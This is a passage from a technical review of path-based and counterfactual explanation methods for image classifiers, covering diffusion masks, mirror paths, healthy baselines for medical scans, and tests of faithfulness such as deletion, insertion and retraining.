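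The researchers acknowledge that the constraint also hides changes in how objects interact, because the rest of the scene has to stay as it was.

### Masks that move during the edit

A region that is right at the start may be wrong later. A smile begins at the mouth but also changes the cheeks and eyes. Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, therefore choose the region again at every step of a diffusion model. Starting from a partly noised copy of the photograph, the algorithm

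1. calculates how the loss for the target class responds to each pixel of the current predicted picture,
2. selects the 5% or 10% of pixels with the largest gradients as a wide mask, and the top half or quarter of those as a narrow one,
3. removes some noise inside the wide mask, guided by the classifier, and restores the equally noisy original everywhere else, and
4. predicts the finished picture again, keeping only the part inside the narrow mask and filling the rest from the photograph.

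The researchers tested the parts of the method on CelebA, a collection of faces, by adding or removing a smile. The *flip rate* is the share of images for which the classifier's decision changes:

| Version | FID | Face attributes changed, on average | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 15.94 | 5.71 | 100% |
| Fixed mask | 4.21 | 2.98 | 99.7% |
| Updated mask, same size for both uses | 0.71 | 2.66 | 100% |
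| Updated wide and narrow masks | 0.71 | 2.78 | 100% |

Without a mask, editing a smile changed almost six attributes. Using any mask cut that number by about half, and updating the mask made the images more realistic. The separate narrow mask had little effect here except to make the change in class probabilities more decisive.

On ImageNet, the results depend on the measure used. *Similarity* below compares a network's internal representations of the original and edited images, where 1 means identical. DVCE and ACE are older diffusion methods. DVCE can change any part of the image, while ACE limits its edits based on pixel differences.

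| Method | Zebra/sorrel: flip rate | FID | Similarity | Egyptian/Persian cat: flip rate | FID | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVCE | 57.8% | 33.1 | 0.62 | 98.5% | 46.6 | 0.59 |
| ACE (ℓ₂ version) | 81.0% | 67.7 | 0.90 | 97.0% | 107.3 | 0.78 |
| RCSB, 10% region | 94.7% | 8.0 | 0.88 | 100% | 23.0 | 0.87 |
| MaskDiME | 99.7% | 32.5 | 0.94 | 100% | 36.2 | 0.87 |

Both sets of researchers caution that methods get better FID scores when they leave more pixels unchanged. The effect seems large. When RCSB could change the whole animal instead of a tenth of the picture, its FID rose from 8.0 to 32.8 for zebras and sorrels and from 23.0 to 52.0 for cats, which is about what DVCE scored without any constraint. Part of the rise comes from a smaller sample, because the researchers dropped pictures in which the animal filled more than 40% of the frame.

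MaskDiME runs more than 30 times as fast as DiME, the method it builds on, and needs about a tenth of the memory of RCSB. Guo and colleagues also note that its edits agree with a saliency map of the classifier, but this is weak support because the map and the masks both come from the classifier's gradients. The masks show where the classifier is sensitive during the edit, and the researchers acknowledge that on ImageNet these gradients can be noisy enough to misplace a mask.

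*Simple Localized Counterfactuals* (2026) first collects gradients over up to 25 steps to build a single mask that marks where to make the change. It then edits only the masked part of a latent code until the predicted class changes. Its images of faces are less realistic than those of competing methods.

### Paths that people can watch

The methods so far present a finished image, and the steps towards it are mostly noisy intermediates. To get a sequence worth watching, one can run the search on a generator's latent code w instead of on pixels:

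w ← w + η × ∇ log F_new(G(w))

G is the generator and η is the step size. The search starts from the code of the original photograph, and every step produces a complete picture, so the bee turns into a fly frame by frame. The method works with an existing generator such as StyleGAN3 and has no penalty weights to tune. Given labels for attributes such as glasses or hair colour, one can also score how much each attribute changed and average the scores over many photographs.

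A path to another class depends on how the generator arranges its latent codes, so a step that makes a face smile may also make it look younger. *Explaining in Style* (2021) criticises earlier generative counterfactuals for changing all the relevant attributes at once. Its own method, StylEx, changes them separately.

Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, take the path from the classifier instead. Their method, Mirror-CFE, uses the list of features z that the network computes just before its final layer. That layer is linear, so the boundary between two classes in feature space is flat. With v for the difference between the two classes' weights and d for the difference between their constants, the boundary is where v·z + d = 0. The path runs straight through it, at a right angle:

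z(k) = z − 2k × (v·z + d) / ‖v‖² × v

The path reaches the boundary at k = 0.5 and the mirror image of the starting point at k = 1. (The printed formula omits a division by ‖v‖, and without it the path would generally miss both points.) The difference between the two logits changes at a constant rate along the path. If a digit classifier's logit for "4" starts 3 higher than its logit for "9", the probability of "4" in a choice between the two falls from 0.95 at the start to 0.82 at k = 0.25, 0.50 at the boundary and 0.05 at the end.

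A trained decoder turns each point on this line into a picture. The researchers first penalised the decoder for differences from the original image, but it learned to add invisible noise that changed the class. They replaced this penalty with one on relative distances. If a point is twice as far from a real "9" as from the original "4" in feature space, its picture should also be roughly twice as far from the "9" as from the "4" in pixel space.

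The researchers distinguish the first frame with the new label from the last frame of the path. On MNIST, both reached the intended class every time, with an average pixel change of 0.16 for the first and 0.26 for the last. In their examples of clothing and blood cells, however, the first frame with the new label was mostly adversarial, and visible changes appeared only later. This is a good reason to show the whole path, since a method that stops as soon as the label changes would have returned only the adversarial image.

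Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that changes early in the path are the most critical and later changes are merely helpful. The adversarial early frames are evidence against this reading. The design is another reason to doubt it, since the decoder can alter a larger part of the image as k increases, and some changes may come late only because the decoder couldn't reach those places earlier.

### Realism and small changes as targets

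Most comparisons score counterfactual images on how real they look and how close they stay to the original. Chowdhury and colleagues' own results show that these measures can be misleading. On MNIST, an older method called REVISE had the best FID of the seven entries (1.96) and the smallest pixel change (0.08), but only 2% of its images reached the target class. Mirror-CFE's first flipped frames scored worse on both measures (3.25 and 0.16), but all of them reached the target class. The researchers suspect that REVISE's good scores reflect adversarial images. Since so few of its images reached the target class, REVISE may instead have hardly changed the digits.

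Requiring the path to end in another class doesn't ensure that it explains the classifier's decision. The smallest change that flips the class is usually an adversarial one. A perfectly realistic image of a fly shows what flies look like, but not necessarily which features the classifier uses to recognise them. The image of a jay transformed into a bulbul looked realistic, stayed close to the original and changed the label, but it still didn't explain the decision.

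Chowdhury and colleagues therefore add two checks. The first measures how closely the features of the decoded picture match the intended point on the path. A close match ties the picture to the classifier but, as with IG², doesn't guarantee a realistic image. The second blurs each counterfactual and runs the classifier again, assuming that blurring removes adversarial noise. On MNIST, blurring reduced the share of images with the target label from 100% to 74% for PGD, a standard adversarial attack, but only to 99% for Mirror-CFE. On blood cells, though, 99% of both PGD's images and Mirror-CFE's first flipped frames kept the target label, even though the researchers called their own example from this dataset adversarial. Passing the blur check is therefore not good evidence that a change is meaningful.

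### Healthy images as baselines

In medicine, the useful comparison is often between a patient's scan and the same scan without the disease. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) uses the disease-free version as the baseline for Integrated Gradients.

The blackbird problem can be serious in manometry, which records pressure along the oesophagus. Disease can appear as missing normal pressure waves, which leaves the affected region close to black, so a black baseline gives that region almost no credit. Geiger and colleagues ask instead for a baseline that has a neutral class score, looks like a plausible scan and stays close to the patient's own scan.

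Two methods generate a healthy version of the scan. One encodes the scan and uses the classifier to move its latent code towards "healthy". The other adds noise to the scan and removes it with a diffusion model trained on healthy and diseased scans, without using the classifier. The attribution map is then calculated in nearly the same way as in Eckstein and colleagues' discriminative Integrated Gradients, but the map itself is the explanation, with no swap test afterwards.

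The main measure was the share of attribution that fell outside the region that experts had marked as diseased, so lower is better:

| Method | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black baseline | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Blurred baseline | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Random noise baseline | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Guided path | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| IG² | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Raw difference from the diffusion image | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
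| Healthy baseline, diffusion | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Healthy baseline, latent code | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

The healthy baselines did best on manometry and brain scans. Among the methods that don't use the latent-code baseline, the diffusion version did best on all three datasets. The gain on chest X-rays was small, and most of the attribution there still fell outside the marked region. Using gradients worked clearly better than using the raw difference, as it had for synapses. Averaging over 50 healthy images instead of using one barely changed the results.

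Random noise did poorly, although Kavak and Wachinger found it the best baseline for ordinary photographs. The two results don't directly conflict, because Geiger and colleagues used a single uniform noise image and measured agreement with experts rather than the effect of removing pixels.

That measure favours healthy baselines. If a baseline differs from the scan only where the disease is, all the attribution must fall there, whatever the classifier uses. Suppose a classifier relies on a label that one hospital prints on its X-rays. If the generator leaves the label unchanged, the label receives no attribution and the map hides the shortcut. This is the same problem as with the blackbird, but the map is more convincing because it looks medically sensible.

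Geiger and colleagues found a hint that the regions experts marked may differ from the evidence the classifier uses. They kept only the part of the black-baseline map inside the marked region, then replaced the pixels it ranked highest. The class score should have fallen quickly, but it didn't on any of the three datasets. The classifiers may have also used information elsewhere, or the replaced pixels may have disturbed them in some other way, and the experiment doesn't show which. The researchers therefore set such removal tests aside, which is understandable but leaves agreement with experts as the main evidence.

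### Counterfactuals without a generator

The generator confound disappears if there is no generator. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, argue that explaining one opaque model with another makes it hard to know which of them produced a given change. Their method borrows from real scans that the classifier has labelled as diseased. For each of these, a program called ReX first finds a small set of pixels that is enough for the diagnosis. To explain a scan labelled "healthy", the algorithm then

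1. finds the most similar diseased scan,
2. lists the pixel values in that scan's explanation,
3. places a small rectangle on the healthy scan, either at the corresponding position or where a doctor chooses,
4. shifts the pixels in the rectangle step by step towards the nearest values on the list, until the label changes or the image has changed too much, and
5. tries a larger rectangle if necessary, and smooths the outline at the end.

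The algorithm transfers only brightness or colour values, not their arrangement, so the result may not look like a tumour. Kelly and colleagues accept this because they want to audit the classifier rather than simulate a disease, and an auditor should know if a patch with no medical meaning produces the label "tumour".

The tests used 560 brain scans and 277 pictures of skin lesions. The better version used explanations whose pixels are both sufficient and necessary for the diagnosis. It changed the label within a moderate perceptual distance for 85% of the brain scans, and within a larger one for 67% of the skin pictures. A GAN and a diffusion model changed the label more often on the skin pictures when larger distances were allowed, but sometimes by producing what looked like a different lesion. The GAN's outputs also resembled each other far more than the originals did, which suggests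 that it had learned one pattern that worked on almost any image.

Limiting the distance favours a method that searches for small changes, and an ordinary adversarial attack might do even better. Restricting the values to those from real explanations gives some protection, because the algorithm can't add arbitrary noise. But those values come from the same classifier, so if it relies on a scanner artefact, they will include the artefact's brightness. This helps an audit if the auditor can recognise the artefact from a small patch of altered pixels. Kelly and colleagues leave to future work whether clinicians can use the images this way.

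## How the explanations are tested

Nobody knows exactly which pixels a classifier used in an ordinary photograph, so an attribution map can't be checked against a known correct answer. Most tests instead alter the image, the class or the classifier and check whether the result is consistent with the map. Different tests intended to measure faithfulness can still give conflicting results.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares three criteria. *Infidelity* is the error in predicting changes in the classifier's output from the attributions. *Sufficiency* is the drop in class score when only the top-ranked features remain, so lower is better. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop when those features are removed, so higher is better. In the earlier example with two seals, a map that marks one seal has perfect sufficiency, because that seal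 alone keeps the probability at 0.9. But its comprehensiveness is zero, because the probability also stays at 0.9 when that seal is removed and only the other remains.

### A deletion curve with numbers

To compute a *deletion score*, one replaces the highest-ranked pixels first, runs the classifier after each step and averages the class scores. Take the bee photograph with four equal regions again, and a map that ranks the abdomen first, then the wings, the flower and the sky:

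| Share replaced | Regions still visible | Probability of "bee" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | all four | 0.9 |
| 25% | wings, flower, sky | 0.2 |
| 50% | flower, sky | 0.1 |
| 75% | sky | 0.1 |
| 100% | none | 0.1 |

For this order, the average over the first four rows is 0.325, as calculated earlier. A map that ranked the wings above the abdomen would score 0.425, which is worse, because the probability would still be 0.6 after the first step.

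The exact score depends on how the program calculates it. Including the last row gives 0.28, while joining the points with straight lines and measuring the area underneath gives 0.225. With 100 steps these differences shrink to less than 0.01, but scores from curves with few steps aren't comparable across papers. The score also depends on whether the program uses logits or probabilities. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues use logits because a class's probability also depends on the logits of all the other classes.

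The score depends only on how a map ranks the pixels, so a map that gives the abdomen 51% of the credit and the wings 49% scores the same as one that gives them 99% and 1%.

The *insertion score* starts from the fully replaced image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a higher score is better. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out that if both tests use the same fill and change one pixel at a time, insertion is the same as deletion with the ranking reversed. In practice the fills often differ. Møller and colleagues, for example, follow the convention of black for deletion and blur for insertion.

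The two scores favour different kinds of map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) tests a method that ranks the cells of a grid. A finer grid improved its deletion score from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened its insertion score from 0.402 to 0.340. In Zhang and McMillan's comparison on ImageNet with VGG16, Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score of the established methods (0.039) and the worst insertion score (0.098). Its top-ranked pixels tend to be scattered across the picture, and replacing them with black probably damages shapes and textures everywhere. The probability would then fall quickly even if those pixels weren't the most important ones. Replacing equally scattered pixels at random would show how much of the fall is due to this damage.

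### When the test is also the goal

Write x₍ₖ₎ for the photograph with its k highest-ranked pixels replaced, out of d pixels in total. The deletion score is

(1/d) × [F(x₍₀₎) + F(x₍₁₎) + … + F(x₍d−1₎)]

Now turn the same images into a mask path that shows each one for an equal share of the time, 1/d. Every mask value is 0 or 1. The average class score along the path is the integral of F from t = 0 to t = 1, and since F is constant during each share, the integral is the same sum. The deletion score of a ranking is therefore the average class score along its on-off mask path. (An ablation path must replace area at constant speed, so it has to fade each pixel instead of switching it, but with thousands of pixels this hardly matters.)

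Ablation paths, schedules, nested masks and the ranking network of Møller and colleagues therefore all optimise the deletion score, the insertion score or both.

A good score then proves that the search found an order of replacement that makes the classifier's probability fall quickly, or stay high for a long time, with that particular fill. The probability may have changed because the mask added a misleading pattern rather than because evidence disappeared.

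Breaking this circle requires a test that played no part in the search, and a different fill isn't always enough. Møller and colleagues checked their network with three fills and subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score each time:

| Method | Noise | Black | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE (averages over random masks) | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 |
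| Møller and colleagues' network | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 |

The ranking of the methods is the same in every column. However, the network was trained on the same three kinds of fill, so this check can't show whether it would keep its advantage with a new kind. The same limitation applies to another result, in which the network had to replace only 17% of the pixels with black to change ResNet50's label, compared with 24% for RISE.

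When a search has optimised only insertion or only deletion, testing the other is more informative. For example, the problem with Zhang and McMillan's unconstrained nested masks showed up under deletion but not under insertion. Another test replaces random groups of pixels and measures how well their attributions predict the change in class score. An algorithm that optimised a single order has never trained on these groups. But this test needs attributions whose magnitudes are meaningful, and Møller and colleagues state that the values in their maps only rank the pixels.

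### What replaces the removed pixels

Every removal test needs a fill, and the best-scoring explanation can depend on it even for a very simple classifier. Suppose that the class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Replacing pixel i with the fill value bᵢ then lowers the score by

wᵢ × (xᵢ − bᵢ)

where wᵢ is the pixel's weight. The deletion score is lowest if one replaces the pixels with the largest values of this product first. The product is also exactly what Integrated Gradients assigns to the pixel when its baseline is b. For such a classifier, no method can beat Integrated Gradients with the same baseline as the test.

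The correct ranking of pixels can depend on the fill used to replace them. For example, if one pixel has weight 1 and brightness 0.9 and another has weight 2 and brightness 0.5, replacing them with black lowers the score by 0.9 and 1.0 respectively, so the second pixel should rank first. Replacing them with a mid-grey of 0.5 lowers the score by 0.4 and 0, so the first pixel should rank first.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove a related result for linear classifiers. When the test replaces removed pixels with black, Integrated Gradients and RISE are among the methods that minimise the deletion score. When it adds uniform noise to those pixels instead, the best methods are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. A pixel's brightness then doesn't matter, because the noise changes the classifier's score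 by the pixel's weight times the amount of noise.

They found the same instability in trained networks. When they compared more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, the ranking by deletion score changed considerably depending on what replaced the deleted pixels. Møller and colleagues' stable ranking doesn't contradict this, since they compared only three methods, whose scores were far apart.

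Insertion rankings were much more stable, which Picard and colleagues attribute to the metric's reliance on images unlike the training data. They measured each altered image's distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far from any training image, whereas most of the deletion score came from closer images. Insertion may therefore mainly measure how quickly adding pixels in a map's order brings the image close to the training data.

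A good fill would remove the information while keeping the picture similar to the images the network was trained on. Picard and colleagues found that, among the usual fills, those that removed more information made the picture less similar to the training images. Even a picture made entirely of fill often produced a confident prediction. Generated content doesn't solve the problem, because it can put the removed evidence back, as with the freight car.

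Their own solution is to optimise a separate fill image for each network, bringing the activations just before the final layer as close to zero as possible so that the image gives the network almost no information. This gave a better trade-off than the other fills. But a patch of that image may not be neutral inside a photograph, because it creates edges and combinations that weren't part of the optimisation. Averaging the scores over several fills takes less computation, and *Learn to Rank* (2026) does this with black, the mean colour and blur. Averaging makes it harder to score well through a chance match with one fill, but it also hides any differences between the results for each fill.

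The baseline used to *create* an attribution map raises the same issue. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compared eleven baselines for the network EVA-02 and scored the maps on three measures, called ISC, deletion and AIC. Uniform noise did best on ISC. A constant value of one did best on deletion, but the constant baselines scored so similarly (0.5368 to 0.5381) that the exact winner means little. Shuffling windows of the image did best on AIC and worst on the other two measures, so a single measure can't identify the best baseline.

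Kavak and Wachinger found that random noise beats generated baselines, but their removal tests may favour noise. The tests fill removed pixels with the average colour of the training images, which for ImageNet is roughly 0.49 for red, 0.46 for green and 0.41 for blue on a scale from 0 to 1. Their noise is centred on 0.5, close to these values. With a linear classifier, averaging over many such noise images gives each pixel wᵢ × (xᵢ − 0.5), which is very close to the best possible ranking for that fill. This is an inference from a simplified model, not a published finding, and some of their results count against it. Expected Gradients uses training photographs as baselines, so its average colour is nearly the same as the fill, yet its deletion score was 0.174, worse than the 0.127 of a single noise image. The average over 16 noise images also did best on class sensitivity, a test that replaces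 no pixels. Repeating the removal tests with black and blurred fills would show how large any advantage is.

### Overlap with the object

Overlap measures compare a map with a region that a person has marked with an outline or box. The *pointing game* counts how often the highest-scoring pixel falls inside the region. *Top-K intersection* is the share of the K highest-scoring pixels that fall inside it, and *relevance rank accuracy* is the same share when K equals the number of pixels in the region. These tests don't require filling in removed pixels, so they avoid the previous problem.

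Tests of these explanations can be easy to pass without explaining anything. In a test by Sagemüller and Verdier on VOC07, a collection of everyday photographs, always pointing at the centre of the picture succeeded 70.9% of the time. Ablation paths reached 84.3% and Grad-CAM 90.5%. On the difficult subset, the centre succeeded only 41.9% of the time, so results on those pictures are more informative.

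A map that points outside the object isn't necessarily wrong. Sagemüller and Verdier argue that such maps may be the most informative, because they can reveal that the classifier uses the background. A method that always found the object would hide these shortcuts. Overlap with the object is a reasonable rough check when there is independent evidence that the classifier relies on the object, but it measures how plausible a map looks to people rather than how faithfully it reflects the classifier.

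### Changing the class or the weights

If a photograph shows a dog and a cat, the map for "dog" should usually differ from the map for "cat". Kavak and Wachinger test this *class sensitivity* by measuring the structural similarity between the map for the correct class and the map for a random class, where 1 means identical. Guided Backpropagation, an older gradient method, scored 0.98 on ResNet-50. It still succeeded in 84% of pointing games, but its attributions for random groups of pixels had essentially no correlation with the changes in the classifier's output. The method seems to trace objects regardless of which class is being explained. Integrated Gradients scored 0.61, averaged over two classifiers, and the average over 16 noise baselines scored 0.40.

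A lower score isn't always better, though. Two breeds of cat may share most of their evidence, in which case similar maps would be correct. And a method that returned fresh random noise for each class would score close to 0.

The *weight randomisation* test replaces the classifier's learned weights with random ones and recomputes the map. If the map barely changes, it can't depend much on what the classifier learned. This detects methods that behave like edge filters. Møller and colleagues compared the pixel rankings before and after randomisation and found an average correlation of 0.051 for their network, which they take as evidence that it hasn't merely learned to outline objects.

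Passing the weight-randomisation test shows that a map depends on the classifier's weights in some way, but the map can still mark the wrong pixels. Møller and colleagues' mask network takes the classifier's internal features as input, so randomising the classifier scrambles that input. A network trained only to outline objects from the same features would also produce a different map afterwards. Møller and colleagues call the low correlation between maps from before and after randomisation unsurprising for this reason.

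### Retraining after removal

In a removal test, a class score may fall because evidence has disappeared or because the altered picture looks unlike anything in the training data. ROAR (remove and retrain), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, is meant to separate these effects. It computes attribution maps for the whole dataset, removes the highest-ranked pixels from every picture, and retrains the classifier on the altered pictures. The retrained classifier has learned from pictures with missing pixels, so if its accuracy is still low, the removed pixels must have contained the useful information. ROAR therefore treats lower accuracy as a sign of a better explanation.

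Under ROAR, many popular methods did no better than removing pixels at random. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, reproduced that result but traced much of it to the test itself. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest attributions first, so it leaves in pixels with negative attributions, which the retrained model can still use to identify the class.

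Suppose a classifier chooses between "bee" and "fly", and its logits without a bee's wings are 3 for "bee" and 1 for "fly". The probability of "bee" is then 0.88. The wings add 1 to the "bee" logit and 2 to the "fly" logit, which lowers the probability of "bee" to 0.73. The wings therefore get a negative attribution if one explains the probability, but a positive one if one explains the "bee" logit. With the negative attribution, ROAR leaves the wings in every bee picture, because it removes the pixels with the highest attributions. The retrained classifier can then learn to recognise bees by their wings, so an accurate attribution map would get a bad score.

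Cai and colleagues fix the test by keeping the highest-ranked pixels instead of removing them. If a classifier can still learn the task from the 10% of pixels that a method ranks highest, those pixels must be informative, so higher accuracy is now better. The map no longer has to find every useful pixel in the dataset, including ones the original classifier never used.

Full retraining also creates a different classifier from the one being explained. The researchers therefore propose KAFT-C, which starts from the original classifier, freezes everything except the final layer and trains that layer briefly on the altered pictures. With 10% of the data and 10% of the training rounds, it is about 100 times as fast as full retraining. A companion test removes pixels in order of the absolute size of their attributions, so it also removes strongly negative pixels. The overall score is the gap in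 accuracy between the two tests across different amounts of removal.

With this repair, Integrated Gradients beat SmoothGrad, which beat the plain gradient, on all three small datasets. Cai and colleagues had expected this order from the methods' theoretical foundations, and they treat the match as support for their test. This reasoning is partly circular, because the test is meant to check such expectations. The fill problem also applies here, because the test replaces pixels with the baseline that Integrated Gradients uses. The other two methods have no baseline, so some of Integrated Gradients' lead may come from the choice of fill.

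A result on ImageNet suggests that the test can still contradict expectations. Integrated Gradients scored 21.5 on ResNet50 but only 3.3 on SwinT, a transformer, while a version that adds noise to the images on the path scored about 30 on both. Cai and colleagues suggest that contributions cancel along the straight line. Their example is the score (x₁ − x₂)², which is 0 at every point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). They expect averaging over other paths to help, but in this example it wouldn't. Moving x₁ first gives x₁ and x₂ shares of 1 and −1, moving x₂ first gives −1 and 1, and both shares average to 0, as they do on the straight line. The failure on SwinT seems real, but its cause is uncertain.

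Learned masks carry a further risk under both forms of retraining. If a mask keeps a bee-shaped patch, the retrained layers may be able to recognise the patch's outline and ignore the pixels inside. Filling the same masks with unrelated content would test for this.

### The same output by another route

The tests so far use only the classifier's output, so they can't detect pathway rerouting. Zhang and McMillan therefore measure how much of the insertion score remains when the important channels are switched off. They choose those channels from the original photograph before looking at any map, so the choice can't favour a particular method.

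Another test compares the activations for each altered picture with those for the original. In VGG16's last block of features, the mean squared difference was 3.62 for the unconstrained masks and 0.67 for extremal perturbations. Changed activations point to rerouting only when the classifier still produces the label. By cosine similarity, which compares only the direction of the activations, Integrated Gradients (0.26) was even further from the original than the unconstrained masks (0.34), but its insertion score was very low, so its altered pictures mostly failed to produce the label.

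The channel test can also be misleading. With one of the looser forms of the ClipGrad filter, the masks kept only 42% of their insertion score on VGG16, about the same as established methods. Yet in the black-image test, the same form produced the requested class in 95% of cases. A high insertion score should therefore count as evidence of faithfulness only if the learned mask passes both tests.

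### Networks with a known answer

Building a classifier that can't use certain pixels makes part of the correct explanation known in advance. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2025), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, did this with a version of VGG16 by permanently setting to zero the weights that connect the lower part of its last feature map to the decision layers. As a result, the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the area, can't affect the output. After training on ImageNet, the network ranked the correct class among its top five 87.0% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the zeroed weights, so it is still a realistic classifier.

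The researchers then made pictures containing two objects of the same class, one in the usable part and one in the unusable strip. They divided the map's magnitude (the square root of the sum of its squared values) inside the strip by its magnitude over the whole picture. A correct map scores 0%, and a uniform one would score about 49%.

Grad-CAM scored 23% on pictures assembled from two photographs and 22% on generated ones. Opti-CAM scored 33% and 32%, and EigenCAM 52% and 56%. Grad-CAM scored above zero because it gives each feature channel a single weight for the whole picture. If a channel that responds to fur helps the classifier at the top of the picture, Grad-CAM highlights fur at the bottom as well. HiResCAM, which doesn't use a single weight per channel, scored exactly 0%.

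Grad-CAM passes the usual weight randomisation test and does well in the pointing game, where highlighting any visible object of the right class counts as a success. This failure would therefore have gone unnoticed without a known correct answer to compare against.

A score of 0% doesn't show whether the explanation is right about the other 76% of the picture. The plain gradient would pass because it is zero for any pixel that can't affect the output, but it can badly misjudge the pixels that do. Known-answer tests are best for ruling methods out. They also depend on the artificial classifier being similar enough to the one a user wants to explain.

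### Choosing tests for each kind of path

For mask paths, deletion and insertion scores mainly show how well the search worked. They are more useful when computed with a fill the search didn't use and an order it didn't optimise. Sagemüller and Verdier compared scores at several smoothing widths for boundary-straddling paths on 100 photographs. A cluster of suspiciously high scores (above 0.5) disappeared once the smoothing reached 5 pixels, and pointing accuracy peaked at 7 pixels. The channel and black-image tests address the remaining risk of rerouting. The network with an unusable strip would also be a good test, because only the smoothing and the area rules can keep the strip's pixels in a retaining mask. If those pixels stay visible for long, the smoothing and area rules are shaping the explanation.

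Integration paths produce attributions with meaningful sizes, so tests should measure how well those attributions predict the effect of replacing random groups of pixels. Deletion and insertion are fairer tests here than for mask paths, unless the algorithm used them to choose the path or the baseline. The fill should vary rather than always resemble the baseline. Class sensitivity is also worth checking. Completeness is useful for finding numerical errors, but Sarpong and Commey point out that methods that satisfy it by construction pass trivially when it is used to measure faithfulness. The unusable strip is equally uninformative for integration paths, because its pixels have zero gradient on every path and so get zero credit.

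Counterfactual paths don't rank pixels, so ordinary deletion doesn't apply to them directly. The swap test suits them better because it checks which of the visible changes affected the class. A path reduced to a heat map can be tested with a removal test from *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), which addresses questions such as "why a bee and not a fly?". The test replaces the highest-ranked pixels step by step and averages the probability of "fly" minus the probability of "bee", so a higher score is better. Suppose that at one step two maps both lower "bee" to 0.1, but the first raises "fly" to 0.8 while the second raises "daisy" to 0.8 and leaves "fly" at 0. Ordinary deletion gives both maps the same result at that step, but the difference is 0.7 for the first and −0.1 for the second, which shows that only the first highlights what separates a bee from a fly.

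Researchers could test the images themselves with a network that can't use a certain strip of its input. Any change a generator makes inside that strip can't have affected the class, so a viewer who sees the bee's surroundings change there knows that the change came from the generator.

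## How people read the paths

The tests above compare an explanation with the classifier. A person looking at the explanation can still draw the wrong conclusion, because a faithful explanation can be easy to misread and an unfaithful one can look convincing. What a viewer can reasonably conclude depends on the form in which the path appears:

| What the viewer sees | What it can show | What it leaves open |
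|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Where the credit for the class score lies | What it was about the region that mattered |
| Strip of masked photographs | Which visible regions were enough for the label, with this fill | Whether other regions would have done as well |
| Animation towards another class | Changes in appearance that go with a change in the score | Which of several simultaneous changes moved the score |
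| Before-and-after pair | A similar image with a different label | Which differences mattered, and when the label changed |

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp et al., 2023) describes a heat map as showing the "where" of a prediction and a counterfactual image as adding the "what". If a heat map marks the lower half of a lung, the classifier may have responded to cloudiness, the position of a rib or the exposure of the X-ray. An animation in which the lung clouds over narrows down these possibilities, provided nothing else changes.

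### A mask path frame by frame

Suppose that a bee photograph has four regions (head, wings, abdomen and sky) and that a classifier chooses between "bee" and "fly". It gives "bee" a probability of 0.9 when all three parts of the insect are visible, 0.7 for any two, 0.4 for any one and 0.1 for none. The sky makes no difference. A mask path might then produce these frames:

| Frame | Regions still sharp | Probability of "bee" | Label |
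|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all four | 0.9 | bee |
| 2 | head, wings, abdomen | 0.9 | bee |
| 3 | wings, abdomen | 0.7 | bee |
| 4 | abdomen | 0.4 | fly |
| 5 | none | 0.1 | fly |

Frame 2 shows that the classifier doesn't need the sky. Frame 3 shows that the wings and abdomen are enough to keep the label when the rest is blurred, although losing the head lowers the probability. In frame 4 the wings disappear and the label changes, so a viewer may well conclude that the classifier recognises bees by their wings.

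The flip shows only that removing the wings changes the label once the head and sky are gone. If we blur only the wings in the original photograph, the probability is 0.7 and the label is still "bee". If the path had removed the wings before the head, the label would have flipped when the head disappeared. All six orders that remove the sky first have the same retaining score, 0.725, so the region that seems decisive depends on which of these orders the search happens to find.

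The falls in probability also depend on the order, as in the earlier bee example. To find out whether the wings were necessary, the viewer needs to see the original with only the wings replaced, a picture the path doesn't include.

The new label is also easy to misread. The classifier labels frame 4 "fly" because it has to choose one of its two classes and the evidence for "bee" has become too weak, not because anything in the frame looks like a fly.

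No study seems to have examined how people read mask paths. Sagemüller and Verdier report only their own impression that ablation paths are easy to read. Viewers may find the later frames misleading because they have already seen the sharp bee and can still recognise it in the blur. Studies with human participants have used counterfactual paths and heat maps, and their findings may not apply to mask paths.

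### Naming what changes

An animation is of little use if people can't see what changes in it. *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (2020) describes a generator that takes a photograph and a target probability, and produces a version of the photograph that the classifier gives roughly that probability. Raising the target step by step might make a face smile more and more. The generator is trained to make realistic pictures, match the target probability and be able to recover the original photograph.

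The researchers showed these pictures to crowd workers and took a majority vote of eight people on each question. The workers had to say whether age, smile, hairstyle or beard was changing, and the majority was right 77% of the time. It was right for 99% of the changes to a smile but only 50% of the changes to a fringe, where guessing would give 25%.

A further task tested whether people could spot a biased classifier. The researchers trained a smile classifier on data in which everyone who smiled was a man, so it could use gender as a shortcut. Workers were asked whether "smile" or "smile and gender" was changing. The paper reports 94% accuracy, but this counts "smile" as correct even for the biased classifier. Workers mostly missed the bias, choosing "smile and gender" only 12.5% of the time for that classifier.

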